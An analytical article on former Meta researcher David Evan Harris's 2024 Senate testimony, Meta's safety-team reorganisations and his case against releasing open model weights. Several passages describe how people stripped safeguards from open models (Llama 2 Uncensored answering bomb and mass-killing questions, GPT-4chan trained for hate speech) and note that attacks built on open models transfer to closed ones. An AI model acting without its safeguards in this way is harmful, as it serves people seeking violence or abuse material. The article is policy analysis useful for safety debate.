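# David Evan Harris on Meta's safety-team cuts and the risks of open model weights

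## Who Harris is and what he told the Senate

David Evan Harris is an American researcher and lecturer who worked at Facebook, later renamed Meta, from 2018 to 2023. He was a research manager on the Civic Integrity team, which worked on election interference and related harms, and on the Responsible AI team, which studied unfairness and other harms of the company's own AI. Since leaving, he has argued that AI companies will not police themselves and that lawmakers should not exempt AI models that anyone can download. He made both arguments in articles from 2023 on and in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024.

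*David Evan Harris*, a profile from CITRIS, a technology research institute of the University of California, gives the fullest account of his career. For nearly five years at Meta he ran teams of quantitative and qualitative researchers who studied subjects including AI fairness and governance, election integrity, misinformation, hate speech, political violence, and the online safety of activists, journalists and politicians. Before that he spent ten years as a research director at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation. His master's degree is in sociology, and the methods CITRIS lists for him include ethnography, interviews, survey design and scenario planning. So he came to AI through the study of its social effects. He told the senators that his background was in bias, deepfakes, elections and lately harm to children, and that as a sociologist he had found it hard to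 decide what he thought about AI wiping out humanity.

He now teaches at UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business, where his courses include AI ethics and civic technology. He also advises the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a civil society group that drafts and promotes state legislation. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (Harris, 2024), he said binding AI regulation had been his priority since leaving Meta. He therefore testified to the Senate as both a former insider and a working advocate, with two bills awaiting a governor's decision that week.

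### Weights, open models and the Llama leak

A language model is a very large network of simple calculating units. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the network's output is good. The resulting file of weights is, for most purposes, the model, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run it.

Companies handle that file in two ways. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps the weights of its main models on machines it controls. People use the models through a web page or a programming interface, and the company can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair faults. With an open-weight model, the developer lets anyone download the file, and users can then run and alter it out of the developer's sight. People often call such models "open source", although the developer may withhold the training data and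 code. Harris prefers the more critical term "unsecured".

Llama is Meta's family of language models, and the first of them leaked. Guzman (2023) reported the leak in Fortune on 8 March 2023, in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research*. Meta had offered the model to approved researchers and government organisations, but someone posted it to 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could then download it and tamper with it. Meta said it would continue its open research practices despite the leak, and in July 2023 it released the successor, Llama 2, for download.

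### The articles, June 2023 to August 2024

Harris first warned publicly about the risks between those two events, in a Guardian column of June 2023. According to a CITRIS notice summarising the column, he wrote that anyone with a sufficiently powerful computer could run LLaMA (as Meta then spelled it) with no safety systems in place, and could use it to make false content more convincing or to script deepfake videos of political candidates. He thought the danger grew "exponentially" once the people in control of a model meant to abuse it. The column concerned a model that Meta had shared with a limited group and then lost control of, before the company had decided to release one to the general public.

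On 4 December, Tech Policy Press published Harris's next and much longer piece, *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Harris, 2023), which gave more context for the concerns about which he "spoke out" in June. He described himself as a long-time participant in the open-source movement. He said his students had added some 439,000 words to Wikipedia and his video charity, the Global Lives Project, had given nearly 500 hours of footage to the Internet Archive. He also made twenty-one policy recommendations, timed for the last negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and for a public consultation that the White House had just begun. They include licensing, liability and provenance data, the three things he would later ask the Senate for.

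Harris also wrote in that essay that he had changed his mind. He had begun by looking for rules that would apply only to open models, but found that nearly every rule he could think of made sense for closed ones too. This probably helps explain why his later testimony is almost entirely about AI companies in general.

In January 2024 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large engineers' association, ran his article "Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous", which repeats passages of the December essay nearly word for word. His second piece for the magazine, published on 30 August 2024 and written with Dave Willner, a fellow at Stanford University, was closer to an investigation than an opinion piece. It was about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator that people were using to make sexual images of children. Harris and Willner asked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models,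 why it still hosted a model whose training data had included such images. Shortly before publication they found that the model's page had gone. They wrote that the removal was "seemingly" a result of their questions, but they had no confirmation. Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model, and Runway, the company that created it, never replied.

### The hearing

Harris was one of four witnesses who testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law on 17 September 2024. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing, which was subtitled "Insiders' Perspectives". The committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) is the official record. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023. William Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years and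 resigned that February. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face and spoke in a personal capacity.

Blumenthal put all four witnesses under oath, according to Hendrix's (2024) *Transcript* for Tech Policy Press. The oath gives some weight to Harris's account of his own work, including his statement that his two former teams no longer existed, but none to his forecasts or his judgement of which laws would work.

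He made three claims. The first was that voluntary self-regulation does not work, and his example came from inside Facebook. In 2018 the company decided to show people fewer viral videos and more from their friends and family, under the slogan "time well spent". TikTok took up the viral videos, and by 2024, Harris wrote, Facebook and Instagram were fighting to win back users with reels, which are essentially the same kind of video. The example illustrates how a company that holds back loses ground to one that doesn't, but it is about news feed ranking, and Harris gave no figures for how much of TikTok's growth Facebook's restraint had caused.

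On AI itself, he told the senators there had been very little clear progress on the commitments the largest developers signed at the White House in July 2023, which covered matters such as outside testing and the marking of AI-made content. An article he appended to his testimony, by Melissa Heikkilä in MIT Technology Review, is less severe. She graded the companies on all eight commitments after a year and gave "good" or "very good" on five and "more work is needed" on three, though she found no meaningful transparency or accountability overall. Her assessment supports his milder phrase, "not enough", much better than his stronger claim that self-regulation is "a myth".

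Harris also appended quotations from ten chief executives in favour of regulation, and concluded that the companies "don't even trust themselves". The quotations are rather weak evidence for this. The head of IBM, for example, had promised his support only if the rules were "light touch". Harris warned that executives who want regulation in general often oppose the particular bill in front of them. He said that while advising on legislation after he left Meta, he had seen lobbyists in the California legislature turn up at the last minute and get each "shall" in a bill changed to "may", which makes the law optional.

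Harris told one story about life inside the company, in answer to a question on incentives. Soon after he joined Civic Integrity, an acquaintance told him that they never joined teams like that, because the best possible result was that something hadn't happened, which left nothing to show at review time. Harris said he had heard versions of this across the industry, and Mitchell said much the same about promotion.

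His second claim was that the senators already had most of the answers in the framework that Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had published a year before. As Blumenthal summarised it, companies developing high-risk AI would need a licence and have to meet transparency requirements, and an independent body with expertise in AI would oversee them. There would be rules on watermarking and disclosing the use of AI, and companies would be liable when their products breached privacy, violated civil rights or did other harm. Harris endorsed these principles but no particular wording, since the framework was still an outline. Blumenthal said a text would come "very, very shortly" and told the witnesses he would not hold them to support for a bill they hadn't read.

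Harris's third claim was that there was still time. Blumenthal feared that the horse was out of the barn. Harris replied that only the ponies had left and that the "Clydesdales and centaurs" were still inside. He meant uses of AI that were not yet widespread, such as live video deepfakes, automated sexual extortion, and hundreds of thousands of chatbots spreading malicious views.

### What he asked for

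In his written statement, Harris identified liability and provenance data as essential parts of the framework. He added licensing in his spoken answers, and senators pressed him on what each would mean in practice.

- **Licensing.** He compared it with law and medicine, where a person who breaks the profession's code can lose the right to practise. When Senator John Kennedy asked what the code for AI should contain, the answer was general: systems should not injure people, discriminate, or give harmful advice. To Senator Dick Durbin he spoke of licensing and registering both AI systems and the companies that make them, which is a larger undertaking than licensing individual engineers.
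- **Liability.** Companies should answer for the harm their products do. Kennedy wanted to know why existing law was not adequate, and it was Toner who replied. Nobody can yet say, she explained, how responsibility divides among the various firms that build, adapt and deploy a system. Harris's own point, later on, was that without clear rules the companies would end up in court anyway, under laws decades old.
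- **Provenance data.** Harris described several techniques. A chatbot can disclose that it is one. A picture can carry a visible label, which anyone can crop out, or a hidden pattern of pixels, which is harder to remove. A developer can also compute a unique identifier for each item and store it in a database, so that others can look the item up later. Kennedy asked whether any company was doing this properly. Harris named Google DeepMind's SynthID, going by the company's public statements, and added: "Looks good. I haven't tested it."

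The two California bills he had helped draft were narrower and dealt with deepfakes in elections. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both later that day, after Harris testified. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down Assembly Bill 2655 because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and Assembly Bill 2839 because it violated the First Amendment.

### Where open models came in

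Harris, a former Meta employee, mentions neither Llama nor open models in the body of his written Senate testimony, which is under three pages long. He covers the subject in the appendices, where he attached the Spectrum article on image generators and "Not Open and Shut", an article from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. He did not attach "Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous".

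Other details in second-hand accounts of the hearing also need care. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's report, credits Harris with comparing AI rules to credit-card regulation, but Hendrix's transcript attributes the comparison to Toner.

Open models came up in the spoken part of the hearing late in the afternoon, when Blumenthal turned to sexual images of children. Harris gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway and Stability AI made without Meta's involvement. He said that Runway had taken down its copy, but that Hugging Face still hosted other versions and people had since uploaded dozens more. Mitchell, who worked for Hugging Face, replied that she hadn't known. Harris told the senators that the model had been trained on "thousands" of abuse images, a figure Blumenthal had also used, but he and Willner had written "hundreds" in their article eighteen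 days earlier.

Blumenthal then asked what the subcommittee should think about open source. Mitchell, answering first, said that openness is a matter of degree and that a host can require people to identify themselves or complete a training course before they download a risky model. Harris took a harder line. He said companies had pushed for a full exemption for open models in the EU's AI Act, and that the senators should expect the same request and refuse it, because a developer who releases the weights of a dangerous model can never get them back. This is slightly at odds with his assurance that there was still time, unless the time left is only for models that nobody has released yet.

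## What happened to Meta's safety teams

Harris testified under oath that his two former teams no longer existed. He also told the senators that trust and safety teams, the staff who write and enforce a platform's rules against abuse, had "shrunk dramatically" across the industry in two years. The first claim is much easier to check, but team closures are not a reliable measure of staff cuts, because a company can keep everyone from a team it closes or dismiss many safety staff without closing any team. Meta seems to have done some of both between 2020 and 2023.

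### Civic Integrity

Facebook broke up Civic Integrity in late 2020, around the time of the US presidential election. Heath, citing internal memos, reported in The Information that the team had roughly 300 people. They had been at the centre of the company's disputes over posts by Donald Trump and over its influence in fragile countries such as Myanmar. Facebook moved them into a larger organisation called Central Integrity, under vice president Guy Rosen, rather than laying them off. Colleagues expected the team's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, to look for another role when he returned from leave.

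The company has disputed that it dissolved the Civic Integrity team. Media Matters, a media watchdog group, transcribed a television interview in which the anchor asked Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president of content policy, why it had dissolved the team before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Bickert replied that Facebook had built "a bigger team" that included Civic Integrity, and that the safety measures for the election had stayed in place until March. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, which Vote Smart reproduces, senators wrote that Facebook had "disbanded" the team and distributed its members to other parts of the company. Both sides agree that the members stayed at Facebook but were no longer a separate team, though they disagree about whether that change mattered.

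According to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*, a summary of a 2022 New York Times report, Zuckerberg met regularly before the 2020 vote with an election team of more than 300 people from across the company. By the 2022 midterms, roughly 60 people worked mainly on elections, and others split their time. The real fall was probably smaller than the four-fifths these figures imply, since some of the original 300 may also have had other duties. Still, the figures suggest that an organisation can give a problem much less attention without laying anyone off.

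Harris was a Facebook employee throughout this episode, so on Civic Integrity he is a witness as well as a critic.

### Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI

Responsible Innovation was much smaller, and Harris does not list it among his own teams. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set it up in 2018 to help product teams notice possible harms early. When Meta disbanded it in September 2022, it had around two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts (Fortune, 2022). Meta said it would reassign most of them but did not guarantee everyone a new job. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it remained committed to the team's aims.

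Meta created its Responsible AI team in 2019. According to Startup Daily, the team's job was to find problems in the company's AI, such as training data that wasn't diverse enough. In March 2023, after an open letter accused AI labs of an out-of-control race, Meta and two other companies told Fortune (2023) that ethics remained a cornerstone of their AI research. Meta split up the team eight months later.

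Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) cites a Meta spokesperson who said that most of the team's members were joining the Generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to build products, and that others were going to AI Infrastructure. Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* reports that Meta said they would keep working to prevent harms from AI in their new groups. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* quotes another spokesman, Jon Carvill, as saying the changes would let Meta "better scale to meet our future needs". He also said the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

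The November split was also a reassignment. The heavier loss may have come earlier in the year. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site and not a strong source, reported that Meta had already cut the team by half, leaving "a shell of a team". The Decoder mentions a series of shake-ups but gives no number. If CoinGeek is right, the Responsible AI team still existed when Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 but had already lost half its people.

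Harris had probably left Meta by November, since his column criticising the company's handling of Llama appeared in June. His sworn statement about this team is correct, but he may have learned of its end from public reports.

### The layoffs, and the study Harris relied on

Meta's company-wide layoffs cut far more jobs than all three teams had together. According to a Media Matters timeline, Meta announced the first round on 9 November 2022, cutting more than 11,000 jobs, or 13% of its workforce. In March 2023 it announced 10,000 more cuts, which included people who worked on site security, privacy and integrity, so some safety staff did lose their jobs. Whether the losses were "dramatic" depends on how many of them did, and there is little evidence on that.

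When Senator Blumenthal asked whether the same shrinkage had happened at all companies, Harris referred him to *Big Tech Backslide*, a study by the advocacy group Free Press. Harris called it the most comprehensive he had seen, according to Hendrix's transcript, and appended it to his written testimony. Free Press (2023) released the study on 7 December. Nora Benavidez wrote it using the companies' own announcements and press coverage of changes between 1 November 2022 and 1 November 2023. She counted about 40,750 layoffs at Meta, Twitter and Alphabet, the parent of Google and YouTube. Meta laid off about 21,000 of those people, or 25% of its workforce.

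The percentage is about right. If 11,000 jobs were 13% of the workforce, Meta had about 85,000 employees before the cuts, and 21,000 is close to a quarter of that. But the figure covers every kind of employee. Benavidez's timeline of the backslide even includes cuts to a Facebook team that worked on virtual reality. She comes closest to counting safety jobs when she says that "at least several thousand" of the lost positions were critical to moderation and enforcement, but she does not break that number down by company.

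Benavidez also quotes a CNBC report that Meta's layoffs of April 2023 had an "outsized effect" on its trust and safety work. This claim matters most for Harris. If Meta cut safety staff by a quarter, as it did its staff overall, it was saving money in general. A deeper cut would mean it had singled safety out, or at least protected it less. She doesn't give the percentage of safety staff cut, so her account doesn't show which happened.

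The study that Harris offered as evidence of the backslide also does not cover the closing of either team he had worked on. Facebook broke up Civic Integrity two years before the study's period began, Meta closed Responsible Innovation two months before it began, and Meta split up Responsible AI about two weeks after it ended.

The study also has smaller faults. Benavidez dates Meta's first round of job cuts to March 2023 in the main text, but her timeline includes the November 2022 round. She writes that Meta "has admitted" that safety is a cost centre, but her endnote cites CNN's coverage of remarks by Frances Haugen, a whistleblower who had left the company. Free Press is also a party to the dispute. It had helped to organise advertising boycotts of Facebook and Twitter, and its press release ended with a list of demands, the first being that platforms reinvest in safety teams. None of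 this casts doubt on the layoffs, since most of the numbers come from the companies or named news reports, but readers should treat the study as a campaigner's collection of public facts rather than a measurement of safety staffing.

Harris volunteered TikTok as an exception, saying he had "personally" observed it making progress and hiring many of the people whom other companies had let go. So some of the expertise that left Meta and Twitter stayed in the industry. Free Press agrees that TikTok made no mass layoffs and tightened some of its rules, but it calls the enforcement lacklustre and notes that the changes came just before TikTok's chief executive appeared before Congress in March 2023. That timing fits Harris's wider view that companies behave better when lawmakers are watching, though one company's behaviour in one month is weak evidence for it.

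### Meta's figures

The day after Harris testified, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, spoke to the Senate Intelligence Committee about elections. He wasn't answering Harris, but *Testimony of Nick Clegg* (Clegg, 2024) gives the fullest version of the company's case. Clegg said that no technology company did more or invested more to protect elections online. He said Meta had around 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent more than $20 billion on this work since 2016. It had removed over 200 networks of accounts that worked together to mislead people, and had recently disrupted a Russian campaign that used fictitious news sites. He also said Meta's existing defences had so far been able to handle attempts to use generative AI against elections on its apps.

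These results deserve some weight. If Meta was still finding covert campaigns in 2024, then the work did not end when Civic Integrity did.

The staffing figure is harder to use. Meta's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) already gave a total of more than 40,000. Meta gave the same total in early 2023, according to NBC News' *Tech layoffs shrink ‘trust and safety’ teams*, and said it included 15,000 content reviewers. Clegg's "around 40,000" came after the company had laid off some 21,000 people. Meta may have spared almost all of its safety staff. But 40,000 would have been nearly half of its workforce before the layoffs, so the total very likely includes outside contractors, and it is too broad to show the changes Harris was talking about. All 300 members of Civic Integrity would make up less than 1% of it, so Meta could have dismissed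 them and all of Responsible Innovation and still rounded to the same number.

Clegg did not break down the total or mention any of the three teams. The $20 billion is a sum over eight years, so it doesn't show whether annual spending was rising or falling.

### What moving safety staff into product groups can do

Meta's better argument is that safety staff should sit with the engineers. A central team often sees a product late. Toner, the former OpenAI board member, told the senators that the real decisions lie in details such as whether a safety team joins at the start or gets the product "a couple of weeks before a launch deadline". Mitchell said companies find it useful to tell senators that they have responsible AI teams, but usually leave those teams out of critical decisions. Neither was defending Meta, but both complaints support putting safety staff where they can object to a design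 before anyone has built it.

Safety researchers lose independence when they work inside product groups. They report to a manager whose job is to ship the product and who may also decide whether they get promoted. Saunders said that OpenAI often promised customers a release date first and fitted the safety work in afterwards. An embedded researcher has less standing to resist that than someone with a separate boss. Nobody may be responsible for problems that affect several products. Outsiders also lose track of the work, because there is no longer a team whose size or budget they can ask about.

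Which effect is larger at Meta depends on details the company has not given in these statements, such as whether the former Responsible AI staff could delay a release and how much of their time still went to safety after the move. Exact headcounts would not settle the question, because a company can change the terms of a review while keeping the same reviewers. A New York Times article that Harris appended to his testimony describes such a change at Google. In December 2022, alarmed by ChatGPT, Google's top lawyer told the council of executives that discussed product safety that approvals for AI products would go through a faster "green lane". Jen Gennai, the director of responsible innovation, was still in her job and attended the meeting. The executives compromised on a limited rollout and agreed to call the result an experiment.

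### Harris's explanation of the cuts

Harris put the cuts down to incentives, and he gave the senators several stories about them. They rest on different kinds of knowledge.

Harris had heard from an acquaintance and from talk around the industry that prevention earns no credit in performance reviews. He had also heard of people being asked to prove that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies. All of this is hearsay, though Mitchell agreed from her own experience. She added, in Hendrix's transcript, that slow promotion keeps safety staff out of the senior posts from which they could change a company's norms. This explains fairly well why such teams are weak when budgets tighten, but not why Meta would close one in any particular month.

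Harris described a story about a bear that he said he knew was used in at least two of the biggest technology companies, which he did not name. In the story, regulators are the bear and the companies are people running from it. The bear eats the slowest, so a company only needs to stay ahead of one other. In practice, that means spending just enough on trust and safety to be able to point to a company that is doing worse.

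If companies think this way, a collapse in moderation at one of them should make the rest feel freer to relax their own, and something like this happened after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Musk reinstated Trump's account in November, Meta announced in January that it would do the same, and YouTube followed in March. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* likewise argues that Musk's gutting of moderation inspired Zuckerberg to follow on a smaller scale and more cautiously. But this explanation fits the changes to Meta's rules better than the cuts to its teams, because Facebook had dispersed Civic Integrity and Meta had closed Responsible Innovation before Musk owned Twitter. Platformer also points to congressional hearings in which Representative Jim Jordan attacked the companies for discussing content removals with the Biden administration. Such pressure would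 push a company to moderate less regardless of what its rivals did.

Harris's example of "time well spent", Facebook's 2018 decision to show fewer viral videos, comes closest to direct observation, because the company made the change while he worked there. But he is inferring that TikTok grew because of it. In this example TikTok is the less responsible company, taking advantage of Facebook's restraint, whereas in his account of hiring it takes on the safety staff its rivals had discarded. Both can be true, since a company may be careless about what its feed promotes and careful about moderation, or may have changed after Congress took an interest. But together they make it hard to sort companies into responsible and irresponsible ones, as his argument about voluntary restraint tends to do.

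### Changes since the hearing

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta was removing restrictions on what users could say about topics such as immigration and gender. Newsday connected this change with Meta's poor showing later that year in a scorecard from GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group. Facebook, Instagram and Threads scored in the 40s out of 100, below TikTok at 56 and well above X at 30. This ranking fits the bear story, but the scores don't show how far Meta had fallen because GLAAD had changed its method. The scorecard also covers only safety, privacy and expression for LGBTQ users, and doesn't measure staffing.

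Meta reorganised its AI work again in May 2025 to release products and features faster. *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (Axios, 2025) reported, from a memo by the chief product officer, Chris Cox, that the company was dividing the work between an AI products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which would be responsible for technologies including Llama. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely meaning AI about as capable as a person.) The change presumably affected former Responsible AI staff who had stayed in Meta's AI groups, eighteen months after the company had moved them there to "scale". The memo doesn't show how many people work on AI safety at Meta in late 2026, and neither does Clegg's total from two years before.

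## Harris's case against releasing model weights

Harris opposes releasing the weights of powerful models before society can contain their misuse, mainly because nobody can undo a release. He doesn't object to open source as such. In his December 2023 essay, he wrote that no single entity should be the gatekeeper to AI and that some open models pose no threat. He thought developers should be free to release a model if they can show that nobody can repurpose it for harm. He favours tiered regulation, with stricter rules for more capable models.

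### What a developer gives up

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the controls it has when the model runs only on its own machines. Harris gave nine reasons why "unsecured" models are nearly always the best choice for someone who means harm, and most of them result from the loss of these controls.

The developer of an open model doesn't know who is running it or what for, and so can't catch misuse. The developer also can't check whether the model treats some groups unfairly in practice, which is the kind of problem Harris's old team at Meta studied.

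When a model's weights are released, only the user's hardware limits how much it can produce. Harris had in mind propaganda and scams written for each recipient. He listed surveillance separately, but it also depends on volume, since someone could run a model over a stolen database for as long as they liked, looking for likely victims. He made a similar point about watermarks, which a model can strip from large amounts of content automatically.

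Users can remove a model's safeguards and then train it to be better at the abuse they intend. One developer took an open model from the nonprofit EleutherAI and trained it to write hate speech in the style of 4chan. Hugging Face eventually took the result, GPT-4chan, off its site, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it was still available elsewhere. The removal of safeguards is also relevant to Harris's worry about biological and chemical weapons, because safeguards make a model refuse questions about them.

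Developers also can't recall or repair copies of a released model that others have downloaded. A developer who later discovers a dangerous ability can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. Harris called such a release "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society".

His remaining reason is that one company's release can make other companies' closed models less secure. Researchers have used open models to develop attacks that also work against closed ones. NTIA, the US agency that ran the consultation Harris was writing for, makes the same point.

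Closed models are not secure either. Saunders, the former OpenAI employee, told the senators that people could get around the safeguards of every AI system, despite the companies' efforts. Harris accepts that this happens, but says a company can fix a closed model once it learns of the fault, so the difference is mostly in how long a failure lasts. According to NTIA, the usual protections for closed models "do not reliably work" once the weights are widely available. NTIA thinks that weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release may help, but says researchers don't yet understand how well this works.

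The irreversibility of a release is a good argument for waiting when the danger is unclear, because a company that holds a model back can still release it later. But it doesn't show how dangerous any particular model is, or how much harm people could do without it. On those questions, Harris relied on the cost of training. A highly capable model could take tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, he wrote, so only a few governments could do it, whereas hundreds or even thousands of armies, criminal syndicates and terrorist groups could use one that had already been released. He compared restricting access to such models with keeping nuclear weapons in as few hands as possible.

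Harris's own story about TikTok illustrates a weakness in the comparison. If one company withholds its weights and a rival publishes a model that is nearly as good, the first company loses users and prevents very little. Harris wanted binding law for this reason, and he admitted that people would evade it without international cooperation.

Most of the harms Harris describes require either a channel to spread through, such as a social network, or a supplier to exploit, such as a company that makes DNA to order. He would accept more open releases if platforms could reliably detect AI content and suppliers knew what to look for.

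### Llama 2 on a student's laptop

Harris's leading example was Llama 2, which Meta released with a 27-page "Responsible Use Guide". Harris said the creators of a derivative called "Llama 2 Uncensored" promptly ignored the guide. They removed the safeguards, and Hugging Face hosted the result for free download. One of his Berkeley undergraduates told him they had installed it in 15 minutes on a MacBook Pro with an older processor. The student asked it about making a bomb and about killing as many people as possible, and received "compelling, if not fully coherent answers".

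The anecdote is decent evidence that the model no longer refused requests and that a student could use it on an ordinary laptop. It is not evidence that the answers were accurate. Harris doesn't mention an expert checking them or compare them with what the student could have found on the web, and "not fully coherent" suggests that some were poor. Still, there is no obvious reason why the safeguards would be harder to remove from a model that answered correctly, which is what worried him.

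At the Senate hearing, Harris said that a number of companies had released weights "without doing significant safety testing". He didn't name Meta, and the description doesn't fit Llama 2 very well. Human raters judged the chat models' answers to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*), and Meta held back one of the four sizes it had trained because it hadn't had time to test it enough. But more testing of this kind would not have met Harris's objection, because the tests measured the models as Meta shipped them, and good scores don't show how a version without safeguards would behave.

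### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator that Harris raised at the hearing, with computing power that Stability AI paid for. The training images came from LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a report for the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that the index included known images of child sexual abuse. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.)

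The law doesn't allow researchers to search for such pictures. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that his team used software to compare digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material. They then sent the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff were permitted to view the images.

Harris told the senators there were "thousands" of images, but the published counts are lower, or at least less certain. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside bodies verified 1,008 of them. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* gives "hundreds of known images", as does Harris's article with Willner. But Thiel also concluded in his report that anyone holding the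 full set of pictures in late 2023 would have "thousands of illegal images", so Harris had a source for the larger figure.

LAION (2024), the nonprofit that compiled the index, later matched it against some 16 million fingerprints, mostly from child protection groups, and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION called this total an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and said it refuted claims of "many thousands". But LAION had its reputation to protect, and the method finds only images that those groups already knew about. About 30% of the links Thiel's team checked no longer worked, and his "gut feeling" was that the real total was two to five times what they had found.

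These figures cover the whole index, but developers trained Stable Diffusion on only parts of it, and the early versions mainly on the English-language part. LAION's matches in that part number between 788 and 1,257, depending on how much the lists overlap. The best-supported figure for the model Harris named is therefore about a thousand, and "thousands" is accurate only if Thiel's guess is right.

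Nobody knows how much these images added to the model's abilities. According to Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, they did not necessarily have a drastic effect on the model's output but probably had some. Repeated copies of one picture were a particular concern because they reinforced a specific victim's likeness. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* reports on a 2026 study which found that removing images of children from training data gives only limited protection. If filtering is only a partial remedy, the decision to release the weights matters more, which supports Harris's case.

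A case study by the child safety nonprofit Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024) in November, found that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular tools for making child sexual abuse images in dark-web communities devoted to child abuse.

Thiel had already called on legitimate platforms in December 2023 to stop offering the old model, according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. Eight months later, it was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over 6 million downloads in a month, as Harris and Willner wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway removed its copy days after Harris's questions. The company called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator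 training source, researchers say*. Harris acknowledged under oath that his questions might not have been the reason for the removal.

Copies remained on Hugging Face, and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, still offered the original and hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai told Harris and Willner that it didn't know what data the model's makers had used and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Yet in April 2024 it had signed child safety principles that called on companies to limit the distribution of models used to make abuse images. Civitai's conduct is much better evidence that voluntary commitments fail than the quotations from chief executives that Harris appended to his testimony.

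Harris, who said he had done content moderation, asked why a host would let anyone upload a file openly named "Stable Diffusion 1.5". Mitchell offered to follow up, and added that checking for abuse material was very difficult because looking for it can break the law and a filter may censor things it shouldn't. Her legal point is sound for training data, as Thiel's need for Canadian partners shows. But it barely answers Harris's question, since a host can read a file's name without looking at any pictures, though an uploader could change the name.

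So the model could not be recalled. But hosts still had some control over how easy it was to find, and Harris himself said they could push such models into "the hidden corners of the internet". Thiel drew a different lesson from the case. He told Hendrix that he did not oppose open-source principles and that the law should focus more on transparency than on how people distribute models. His team could examine the training images only because LAION had published its index. But a company can release a model's weights without being open about its training data.

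### The rules he proposed

Harris's first recommendation was to pause all new releases of unsecured models until developers met his other requirements and until removing a model's safeguards cost nearly as much as training a similar model from scratch. Llama 2's smallest version took 184,320 hours of chip time to train, and removing its safeguards presumably took a tiny fraction of that. No developer of a capable open model was close to meeting the cost requirement in 2023, so the pause would have had no foreseeable end. It would also have applied only to open models, which seems inconsistent with his conclusion that nearly all the rules should be the same for open and closed models.

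He also wanted developers to register every model above a certain threshold, including those already released. Nobody would be allowed to distribute an unregistered model. A regulator could block any model that failed its tests and take away the licences of developers who repeatedly broke the rules.

Under Harris's proposal, developers would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which he defined to include every risk in his essay. Sites such as Hugging Face would share liability for the models they host. This would be hard on developers of open models, who can't see or stop the misuse. Harris would probably reply that they should consider this before releasing the weights.

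Harris's proposed rules had no exemption for open models, but he acknowledged that closed developers would find the rules much easier to follow. The clearest example is his rule on provenance data, under which the authorities would shut down any system that lacked robust marking by a set deadline. He knew of no open developer whose marks users couldn't easily disable, so an open image generator could not have complied until somebody invented better ones. He suggested publicly funded computing as another way to widen access to AI. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a milder version of his tiers, in which developers might give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users.

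### His thresholds, applied to Llama 2

Harris suggested several criteria for the registration threshold, any one of which could put a model in the higher-risk class. He offered them as "something along the lines of" what the law might say, for a standards body to adjust over time. Three are numerical: more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, a training cost above $100,000, and more than 10 billion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights).

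Llama 2 comes in versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and a common rule of thumb helps estimate where each would fall. The rule is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, with two for the model's prediction and about four for working out how to correct it. Touvron and colleagues trained both versions on 2 trillion tokens, so the smaller one took about 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion operations, or 8.4 × 10²². The costs below assume that one chip rents for $1 an hour, a fairly low price for 2023, and leave out salaries and failed experiments.

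| Threshold | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations | No (8.4 × 10²²) | No (1.56 × 10²³) |
| More than $100,000 to train | Yes (about $184,000) | Yes (about $369,000) |
| More than 10 billion parameters | No | Yes |

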